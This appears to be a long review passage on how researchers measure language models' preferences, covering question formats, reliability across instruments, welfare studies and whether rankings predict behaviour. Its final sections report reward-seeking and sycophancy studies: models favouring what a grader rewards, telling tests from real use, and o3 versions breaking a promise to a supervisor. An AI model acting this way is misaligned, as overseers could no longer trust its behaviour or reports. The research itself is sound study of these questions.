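| Top and bottom ten | Minimal | 79 | 0.03 |
| Top and bottom ten | Low | 98 | 0.04 |
| Top and bottom ten | Medium | 100 | 0.03 |
| Scores | Minimal | 99 | −0.13 |
| Scores | Low | 100 | −0.99 |
| Scores | Medium | 98 | −0.95 |

With low reasoning, the scores produced 100 different rankings, nearly all of which were the listed order reversed. Someone who checked only that the rankings varied would have missed this problem. The scores also followed the list far more closely with more reasoning than with minimal reasoning.

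Picking the best and worst removed nearly all the correlation with the listed order. That rules out a steady drift up or down the list, but a pull towards the middle, or towards both ends, could still produce a correlation near zero. The rankings at low and medium reasoning had a correlation of 0.80, so they agreed on the broad order but not on every place. Early mistakes can also have a large effect, because a statement the model wrongly puts in the bottom ten in the first round can't finish above 91st.

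Chooi and colleagues rejected pairwise comparison because of its price. They estimated that using it to sort 100 statements for 100 voters would cost $8.25, and that the 18,000 rankings they needed for the whole experiment would cost $1,485. At the same price and prompt length, an observer who wants only one model's ranking of 100 options could ask about all 4,950 pairs in both orders for about $1.24. Repeating every prompt 20 times would cost about $25, although long reasoning would cost more. Full-list ranking therefore saves little money for an observer studying a single inexpensive model.

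### Choosing a method

For up to about a hundred options, a sensible default is a round robin with each pair shown in both orders, at a temperature above zero, plus a smaller number of triples to check for menu effects. The query counts below are for ten options, before any repetition.

| Method | Fault it handles | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in both orders | Push from position | 90 prompts | A strong push leaves a tie at temperature zero |
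| Repeated trials at temperature 1 | Weak preferences hidden by position | Often 100 or more trials per pair | Can't establish exact indifference |
| Sorting with repeated comparisons | Random error | At most 44 prompts with an efficient method, in both orders | A persistent wrong answer can misplace an option by many ranks |
| Round robin with Borda scores | Isolated wrong answers and departures from Bradley–Terry | 90 prompts | Hides cycles, and can rank an option above one that beats it |
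| Triples in every order, added to pairs | Values that rise and fall together | 720 more prompts | Doesn't cover menus of four or more unless the model of choice is right |
| Repeated best-and-worst picks | Copying the order of a long list | 5 prompts per shuffled list | An early mistake can move an option from one end to the other |
| Ranking the full list at once | None | 1 prompt per shuffled list | The model may return the listed order or its reverse |

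## Would a different instrument give the same ranking?

Every method in the previous section improves the answers to one kind of question. An observer can use them all and get the same ranking each time, then get a different ranking by switching to another kind of question.

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5's ranking depended on the question format when it advised households on paying for cleaner rivers. In one format, the model voted yes or no on a policy at a stated yearly tax. Haiku voted yes in all 600 first-round trials for a household earning $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000. In the other, the model named the highest tax that a household earning $100,000 should accept, and Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Haiku therefore ranked the policy at $3,000 above no policy when it voted, but below no policy when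 it named a maximum. The difference in income can't explain this, because the richer household should accept more. A habit of answering yes might explain it, since Alexander and Kling didn't reverse the order of "yes" and "no".

Economists call it convergent validity when different ways of measuring the same thing agree. The observer first has to decide which formats *should* agree. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), the film rankings of four large models had an average correlation of about 0.85 across different evaluative wordings. The correlation fell to about 0.3 when the wording asked for a recommendation to a general audience. That drop may not be a fault, because a model can sensibly recommend one film to others while judging another to be better.

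### Welfare studies that disagree

Researchers interested in AI welfare have built several instruments, and the results conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of scores fit large models' forced choices well, but other instruments produced less orderly results.

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) used a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. They told the model to maximise its points, but also that picking 3 would cause it a moment of pain. They then raised the stated pain and looked for the level at which the model stopped picking 3. GPT-4o made a clear switch when they described the pain with numbers, but not when they used phrases running from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They did not compare the two scales quantitatively, because one had ten steps and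 the other eight.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with consequences such as shutdown, deletion and reduced computing power, and also tested a reward of free time. They tested eight models on six kinds of consequence and classified only five of the 48 combinations (10.4%) as coherent. They found no trade-off in 26 (54.2%).

Those percentages depend heavily on the classification. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same answers at every intensity in four of the six categories, which counts as no trade-off. But a model would also do this if it ranked three points above any reduction in computing power, or if it just followed the instruction to maximise points. GPT-4o's response to deletion went from one extreme to the other as the intensity rose, but it counted as only a weak trade-off because the change was irregular. A coherent trade-off required the choice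 share to move in one direction throughout, so a reversal of one trial in 50 was enough to disqualify a response.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, kept the forced choice but changed the task around it. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

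The sizes of the gaps between outcomes were less stable than their order. Trhlik and colleagues computed exchange rates between outcomes by dividing one fitted score by another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Noise alone would produce some of that spread, because it compares the highest and lowest of five estimates.

These studies used different outcomes, models and instruments, so a reader can't tell which of the three caused the disagreement.

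### What generalisability theory measures

A researcher can separate such causes with generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological testing. The theory treats a score as one sample from all the scores the researcher could reasonably have collected. A facet is a condition that could have been different, such as the wording, the instrument or the run. The researcher varies several facets together and estimates how much each contributes to the differences between scores. They then calculate a generalisability coefficient, between 0 and 1, which measures how well the results would carry over to new wordings or instruments.

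Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses invented data to show why repeating a question is a poor substitute for varying it. Three language models grade learners' written requests, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each. The five runs of any one model and version agree almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94. But the coefficient for a single grade is only 0.74 when other models and versions count as equally acceptable. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, because repetition doesn't remove the persistent effects of the model and the wording. Four grades spread over two models and two versions raise it to 0.88.

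### Five instruments, the same 15 outcomes

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to AI preferences by fixing the outcomes and the models and changing only the instrument. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, repetitive work, and being able to leave a distressing conversation. Eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, faced every outcome five times through each of five instruments:

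- choosing between two described states, in the wording of Mazeika and colleagues
- predicting which state it is about to choose
- the points game, with intensity given as a number
- the points game, with intensity given in words
- stating the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another

The instruments produce different kinds of numbers, so Hung rescaled each model's scores within each instrument to a common average and spread. The differences that remain have five sources:

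| Source of variation | Example | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Every model scores shutdown low with every instrument | 17.9% |
| Model and outcome | One model scores shutdown lower than the others do, with every instrument | 2.7% |
| Instrument and outcome | One instrument gives shutdown a lower score for every model | 29.7% |
| Model, instrument and outcome | One model scores shutdown lower than the others do, but only with one instrument | 18.6% |
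| Repeats | The same model and instrument give shutdown different scores on different runs | 31.1% |

Two of these sources distinguish one model's preferences from another's. One (2.7%) holds across instruments, and the other (18.6%) changes with the instrument. The second makes up 87.6% of the two combined, calculated before rounding. Noise alone would produce a smaller share. When Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences, the share that appeared to change with the instrument averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

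The coefficient for a model's distinctive preferences uses the variances behind these percentages:

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{5 \times 5}} \approx 0.348$$

The top line is the variance that holds across instruments. Averaging over five instruments divides the instrument-specific variance by five, and averaging over 25 runs divides the variance between repeats by 25. If Hung repeated the study with five new instruments of the same general kind, the two sets of results on how the models differ should correlate at only about 0.35.

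Researchers often ask for a coefficient of 0.80 before they rely on a measurement of an individual case. That requires a signal-to-error ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4. At 0.348, the ratio is 0.348/0.652, or about 0.534, so it would have to be about 7.5 times as high. With five repeats per instrument, the error is inversely proportional to the number of instruments, so the observer needs about 7.5 times as many, or 38 instead of five. More repeats wouldn't be enough, because even unlimited runs of the same five instruments would raise the coefficient only to 0.42.

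#### The order that models share

The 0.348 concerns how models differ, but an observer who wants one model's ranking doesn't need it to differ from other models' rankings. The five models that Hung could analyse fully had similar rankings, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 between models after averaging over instruments.

Counting the shared order as part of each model's ranking adds 0.1883 to the signal. It also adds 0.3124 to the instrument-specific variance, because an instrument that shifts an outcome for every model distorts each model's ranking. The coefficient then rises to about 0.65 with five instruments, and 11 would be enough to reach 0.80. It is still only 0.27 with one instrument repeated five times.

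Even these figures may overstate the agreement, because some of the instruments are so similar that there are closer to three distinct ones than five. When scores were averaged over all eight models, choosing a state and predicting that choice had a correlation of 0.99, and the numeric and verbal versions of the points game had a correlation of 0.86. But the forced choice had a correlation of 0.01 with the numeric game and −0.29 with the verbal game. A researcher who used only closely related instruments would find high agreement and miss the disagreement between the forced choice and the points game.

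The negative correlation could be the result of a mistake. Hung had to write the favourable wording for the verbal game, and an error there could reverse some of its scores. Such an error would not explain why the rankings from the forced choice and the numeric game barely agree.

#### How much weight the result can bear

The method needs a complete table of scores, so Hung dropped the three models with gaps. Hermes 3 often ran out of space before answering. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of the questions, and whenever its answer to the exchange-rate question was usable, the rate it gave was exactly zero. Llama 3.1 70B was missing only a few scores. The main result therefore comes from five models and excludes Claude Opus 4.8, the model that refused most often.

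Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the analysis, although 96% of its exchange rates were also zero. After the rescaling, its few nonzero answers count as much as another model's full range of answers, which may exaggerate the effect of that instrument. The finding doesn't depend on this alone, since the 87.6% figure stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung removed any one instrument or model. The estimate of 38 instruments is less certain because it depends on a very small variance. If the part that holds across instruments were twice as large, 19 would be enough.

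The instruments may also measure different things. A forced choice measures which of two states the model prefers, while the points game measures how much of something it will accept when that conflicts with an instruction to maximise points. A model could answer both correctly and still produce two different rankings.

The coefficient for human oversight was 0.894, so the five instruments largely agreed on which models accept it more readily. The coefficient was zero for weight deletion and for leaving a distressing conversation, so the instruments didn't consistently show how the models differ on those outcomes. The zero for deletion doesn't mean that the models were indifferent to it.

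### Letting the model stay neutral

The answers an instrument allows can also change the ranking. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, including privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models. For the stated ranking, they asked the models which of two values should take priority. For what they call the revealed ranking, the models chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action.

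One study compared rankings from stated-preference questions with rankings from dilemmas. It tried each format with and without two neutral answers, "equal" and "depends", and excluded neutral answers from the rankings. When models had to choose in both formats, agreement between the two rankings varied widely, and the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. Allowing neutral answers only in the stated-preference questions raised that correlation to about 0.7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

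Both changes result from which choices remain after neutral answers are excluded. In the stated questions, neutral answers remove comparisons that the model would otherwise have settled almost arbitrarily, so the ranking is based on its firmer choices. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral nearly every time. If a model is neutral in 95% of them, only 150 choices remain for ranking 16 values, and a low correlation may then reflect too little data rather than a real conflict between the rankings.

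Allowing neutral answers can change even a general conclusion about models. When only the stated questions allowed them, agreement between the two rankings tended to increase with model capability (rank correlation 0.58 across 16 models). This trend was not significant when both formats forced a choice.

How often models give neutral answers depends on the question. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, models almost never answered "can't decide" about another agent's preferences, but every model that Mahajan and colleagues tested gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the stated-preference questions. "Depends" is often a sensible reply to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, and a model that gives it may still have a definite ranking of concrete actions.

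Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its prompt and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This did not reliably improve agreement, and it reduced it for the Claude models. Part of the gap may come from the labels. A language model decided which values each action served, and the model under test may have read the actions differently.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

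*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used the same 5,144 situations for three kinds of question. A model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, with each pair shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. A different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons, and the model's own answer was mostly about legal options and safety.

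The study covered 35 configurations, each a model with fixed settings, of which 15 were base models without chat training. Ratings and choices could be compared in 17 configurations. The other 18 gave too few usable answers, which is not evidence either way about whether their preferences are stable. In the median configuration among the 17, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. Ten of the 17 also passed every check on coverage, significance and consistency across the four sources of situations.

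Chetvergov and colleagues compared ratings, choices and free written answers. They used software to score each for ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, and then ranked the values for each model. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and written answers, and 0.43 between ratings and written answers.

The lower figures for free answers are hard to interpret because they depend on the scoring software. One program found no values in almost half of the answers, while another found several in nearly every answer. No configuration had enough scored text from all four sources to meet the researchers' standard for a firm conclusion.

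In a further test that avoided the scoring, the researchers offered each model its own earlier answer alongside the prepared responses, in both orders. All 17 configurations that met the standard for this test preferred their own answer. The median was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always a prepared response) to 1 (always its own). A model's writing and choices can therefore agree closely on which response it favours, even when the values inferred from them differ. But the models may have preferred their own answers for reasons other than values, such as a familiar style.

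### Poor measurement or no single ranking?

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, argue that if several independent measures agree under many conditions, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. Disagreements like these are less informative, because the model may have a stable ranking that the instruments distort, or it may have no ranking until a particular question produces one.

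Poor measurement clearly explains some of the disagreement between rankings. A habit of voting yes, a column of zeros and an instruction to maximise points can all change the apparent ranking without changing what the model favours. The high correlation between contexts in the study by Trhlik and colleagues suggests that models have at least a broad order of preference.

The same study offers some support for the other reading. In a separate test of country preferences, changing the context significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in 10%. All five models also shifted in the same direction, favouring countries of the Global South more when writing a video script and countries of the Global North more when given no task. A systematic distortion could also cause this shift, but the observer would then have to say which context is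 free of distortion, and couldn't just assume it is the prompt with no task, because that is a context too.

A combination of the two readings fits the evidence best. Outcomes that are far apart in preference, such as nuclear war and receiving a dollar, stay in the same order in every context, while the order of closer outcomes depends on the question. Hung's 15 outcomes may be closer together than Trhlik and colleagues' 50, which would make the rankings differ more between instruments. Running those 50 outcomes through Hung's five instruments would test this.

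Other experiments could separate the readings more directly. Buchanan and Foster trained a model towards a known attitude to risk and recovered that attitude from its choices. An observer could do the same with a ranking of tasks, teaching it through many formats and then testing the model with instruments it had not seen. If the instruments disagreed about a ranking the model had learned well, they would be poor instruments. If they all recovered the ranking but still disagreed about ordinary models, those models would be less likely to have a single ranking.

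The observer could also fit one ranking to several instruments at once, with a separate distortion for each, and use it to predict the results of an instrument left out of the fit. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does part of this by fitting choices from ten instruments with one shared utility function. The distortions must be simple, such as a fixed push towards "yes", because an observer who allows any distortion can make any ranking fit, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

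## Does the ranking predict what the system does?

Several question formats could produce the same ranking even if it only describes how a model answers questions. People who give a model work need to know whether the ranking predicts what it does outside the test, such as how well it writes a report or how it shares money with a partner. Researchers have begun to check this and have found that even very orderly rankings sometimes predict almost nothing about such behavior.

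### Working towards a preferred outcome

A model that prefers one outcome to another might work harder when the preferred outcome depends on its work. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted Thurstone scores for seven models in four domains, which gave 28 rankings. Three domains covered saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The fourth covered policy proposals.

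Each model then did the same writing task under two prompts. In both, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the text won a competition, and only that outcome differed. The task was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. One outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which text was better.

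There were 75 pairs of outcomes for each combination of model, task and domain, for a total of 8,400 comparisons. More than half ended in a tie. Among the rest, the text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

A result so close to 50% could mean that the judges can't recognise better work, or that the models ignore this part of the prompt. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other things about the prompt and judged the texts in the same way:

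| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |
| High-ranked outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |

The appeal for effort clearly improved the text in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect it when they did. The harmful outcomes lowered quality, so the models respond to what the sponsor would fund. A wider gap between the two outcomes' scores made no clear difference, and neither did letting the models reason first, which the researchers tried on the essays. The models wrote no better when they had the prospect of saving 1,000 people than they did for a competition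 with nothing at stake.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives. The evidence is strong for writing quality, but the reason is less clear. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Also, most low-ranked outcomes in the life-saving domains are still good, such as saving one jellyfish, so a helpful assistant has no reason to write badly for them. The policy proposals are a better test because models ranked some of them, such as a total ban on abortion, as things to avoid. A wider gap in scores had no clear effect there either.

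The results for harmful outcomes suggest that a model may withhold effort only from a cause it would object to serving. Its ranking of acceptable outcomes would then predict little about how hard it works, though it might still predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Giving advice and refusing are choices between options, which may be why a ranking predicts them better than it predicts effort.

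### From choice tasks to games

In October 2026, Axel Abels, Elias Fernández Domingos and Tom Lenaerts compared simple choices with behaviour in games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, they gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B 15 choice instruments, ten established and five new. The models also played three games with a scripted partner, whose strategy the prompt disclosed. In one game, players contribute to a shared fund; in another, they pay to avoid a possible collective loss; and in the third, they draw on a resource that can collapse.

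Abels and colleagues described the models' preferences in both settings with one utility function. Apart from a constant scale, it is

$$U = \theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\right] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E$$

where $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is the partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weight $\theta_a$ measures altruism. Suppose that contributing one token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner. The contributor loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.8. If inequality and the environment don't matter, a model gains utility by contributing only if $\theta_a$ is above one third.

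A model with a high $\theta_a$ might still keep its tokens because it plans badly. The researchers therefore estimated the preference weights together with several kinds of error, such as looking only one round ahead, repeating the previous move and choosing at random. This method predicted new choices better than one that assumed the models played optimally.

When the prompt did not say what to value, the two settings gave very different results. In the choice tasks, all three models weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally and gave the environment a high weight. In every game, $\theta_a$ was close to zero and the environment mattered much less. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than their answers in the choice tasks predicted.

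One test used prompts that told each model what to value, with 23 different profiles. Preferences fitted to a model's moves in one game usually predicted its moves in a second game at least as accurately as assuming that it followed its instructions perfectly. This is encouraging for prediction, but part of what carried over may be the way the models follow instructions, rather than preferences they have without them.

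Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so the wording may have encouraged the models to favor themselves. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors. To predict how a model will share resources, an observer should still prefer evidence from a similar game over answers to a list of simple choices.

### The costs that decisions imply

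When a decision involves uncertainty, the choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. A model may call a patient healthy because it thinks disease is unlikely, or because it gives little weight to missing a case. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated beliefs from preferences by asking for a probability in one prompt and a decision in another. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical diagnosis. Each model could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

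Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.3 for a deferral. If the probability of disease is $p$, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of $1-p$ and ruling it out has an expected penalty of $4p$. A model that minimises the expected penalty rules the disease out when $p$ is below 7.5%, diagnoses it when $p$ is above 70%, and defers in between. An observer can calculate the ratios between the penalties from the probabilities at which the decisions change. Yamin and colleagues did this with a Luce-type model.

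Decisions based on the fitted costs matched 61 to 82% of the models' actual decisions. Decisions based on the costs the models stated when asked matched only 24 to 60%. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, since the researchers estimated them from the same decisions used to test them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, where a simple habit of deferring could also explain many of the matches. Even so, the models' stated costs predicted their decisions poorly.

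Predicting decisions under a new prompt is a harder test of the fitted costs. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, and predicted how much the models' decisions would improve if they adopted those costs exactly. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. The researchers then gave the models the correct probability of disease instead, and predicted the improvement assuming the models' costs would stay the same. The correlation was −0.26.

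The second prediction failed because stating a probability also changed the penalties that fit the decisions. The models deferred less, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. When the prompt included the model's own earlier probability estimate, GPT-5 with high reasoning made the choice its fitted penalties implied in 100% of cases, up from 75%. A model can therefore be perfectly consistent under each of two prompts but weigh the same mistakes differently in each.

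### Task choices and free time

Wang and colleagues found closer agreement between choices and unprompted behaviour. They let 20 models write about anything, and 84% of the 400 essays were contemplative, on subjects such as memory, attention and silence. They then used a language model to help write 20 questions that would elicit similar essays, and compared these with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model ranked the "leisure" questions above all nine categories of real ones.

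The models' free writing therefore predicted their choices, although the style of the questions may explain part of the result. A language model helped write the leisure questions, and the tested models generally preferred well-written questions. The agreement may also be limited to writing. When Wang and colleagues gave the models software tools and free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

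Anthropic, the developer of Claude Mythos Preview, included a similar test in the model's April 2026 system card, a report on its abilities and safety. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of that section, models chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 synthetic ones. The strongest predictors of whether models chose a task were ratings of how helpful, harmless and difficult it was. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and was the first with a statistically significant preference for tasks that called for autonomy. Anthropic has since released newer models.

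These correlations describe the kind of task a model chooses, but not how well it does the task. Developers also reward helpful and harmless behaviour in training, so a model might choose such tasks because it prefers them or because it has learned that this is the right answer.

### Are the choices truthful?

Economists have a similar problem with people, who may have a reason to misstate what they want. In an example from Ohio State University, a participant chooses between a left shoe and an apple, then between a right shoe and a banana, and keeps both picks. Someone who would rather have an apple than a single shoe may still pick the left shoe, because two shoes make a pair. The experimenter then learns about the participant's preference between bundles, but wanted to learn about single items.

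The usual remedy is to collect all the picks, draw one menu at random and carry out only the pick from it. A short proof shows why the participant should then pick their favourite every time. Let the menus be $M_1,\dots,M_n$, each with some chance of being drawn. Let $t_k$ be the participant's favourite on $M_k$, and let $s_k$ be the pick under some other plan.

1. If the draw selects $M_k$, the truthful plan delivers $t_k$ and the other plan delivers $s_k$.
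2. Both options are on $M_k$ and $t_k$ is the favourite, so $t_k$ is at least as good as $s_k$. It is strictly better if the two differ.
3. The truthful plan is therefore never worse, whichever menu comes up, and it is better for at least one menu.

The last step to a truthful answer assumes statewise monotonicity, meaning that the participant prefers a plan that is never worse and sometimes better than another. The participant doesn't have to maximise expected utility or even know the odds of the draw. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) proved in *Incentives in Experiments* that, under this assumption alone, drawing one menu is essentially the only payment scheme that guarantees truthful picks. Their later work on which facts a list of menus can reveal builds on the same idea.

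The menus also have to be fixed in advance. If choosing sorting from the first menu leads to a second menu that includes metaphors, someone who wants metaphors may choose sorting even if they like it least. Adaptive methods need fewer questions but can create this incentive.

The assumption that more consistent choices are more truthful can fail in people. *Separated Decisions* reports that drawing one decision at random produced truthful choices when the questions appeared on separate screens in random order, but not when participants saw them together in an ordered list. The separate screens also produced more intransitive choices.

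### What counts as receiving an option?

In economists' choice experiments, a person receives the option they choose, such as money or a shoe. The closest equivalent for a language model choosing a task is having to do it, so Wang and colleagues present their design as a version of the economists' method. In their occupational experiment, they stopped each answer after 300 tokens, so the models never finished the work. They argue that this doesn't matter because the models didn't know about the limit when they chose. On this view, a model only has to expect to do the task it chooses.

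Wang and colleagues didn't need a random draw, because each conversation contained one choice and the model carried it out. No conversation could end up with two options that are worth more together, like a left and a right shoe. This works if the conversation is what receives the option. If the recipient is the model as a whole, it receives the results of about 2,500 choices and might, for example, favour variety among them. The theorem doesn't specify whether the agent is the conversation or the model.

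Experimenters can't deliver many of the options they offer, such as a 10% reduction in global poverty. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, though no update would follow. Honesty won 84% of its comparisons on average and pride won 10%. Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride 18% of the time when the update was for itself and 37% when it was for another AI assistant. Yazan suggests that models may have learned not to claim pride for themselves. If so, pride's low rank reflects what is appropriate for an assistant to say, and may be weak evidence of which update the model would choose if it could have one.

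Yazan's prompt told the models that there was no right answer and that nothing was being scored, but a model may not believe this. If it doesn't, the random draw can't help, because the proof assumes that an agent cares only about the option it receives. Under that assumption, picks from menus that aren't drawn have no consequences. But if a model chooses whatever it expects a reader to approve of, every pick has a consequence, whichever menu is drawn.

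### Choosing to please a grader

During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that pursues the developers' aims.

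Even perfectly consistent choices would not show whether a model is picking what it predicts a grader will favour. Suppose a model predicts that a grader favours metaphors over clues, clues over conversion, and conversion over sorting, and always picks the task it predicts the grader favours most. Its picks from all eleven menus fit that ranking, so they obey WARP and contain no cycles. A model that had the same ranking without any prediction about a grader would make the same eleven picks. Adding menus, running more trials and testing every order of the options would confirm the ranking but would not distinguish the two models.

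The difference matters for prediction even if "preference" means only a pattern in choices. If the model's belief about the grader changes, its ranking will change. Its choices may also change when it thinks no one is scoring them. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal activity appears to largely distinguish tests from real use, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

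Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief by training two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users wanted another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the model follows the grader, each copy should write code in the style its grader supposedly rewards. Giving users the opposite preference rules out the explanation that the model adopts the grader's style because it assumes users like that style too.

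The researchers trained the beliefs into the models rather than stating them in the prompt, because a model may recognise a stated preference as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users were supposed to want. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

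They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions generally sided more with the grader. In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool it needed to finish its work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
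|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents in both cases, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. If someone had tested only the late version that believed the grader rewards honesty, they would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time. They might have concluded that it ranks honesty above finishing the task, but the other copy made the opposite choice almost as often.

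These were unreleased versions without safety training, and the experiments involved code and promises rather than menus of tasks. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce choices that depend heavily on beliefs about a grader, but not how often this happens in the preference experiments. An observer could find out by adapting the method to two copies of the model. One copy would learn that graders favour models that choose creative tasks and users favour models that choose tedious ones, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies still ranked the tasks in the same order, the ranking would be unlikely to depend on what the model thinks a grader wants.

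Covert sycophancy, as Wang and colleagues call it, is a good candidate for such a test. All 20 of their models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features equal, a model would choose a question without an unwelcome answer over one with it about 86% of the time. The models may rank questions with unwelcome answers low, or they may have learned that such answers earn poor ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is responsible, but the choices alone don't show which explanation is right.
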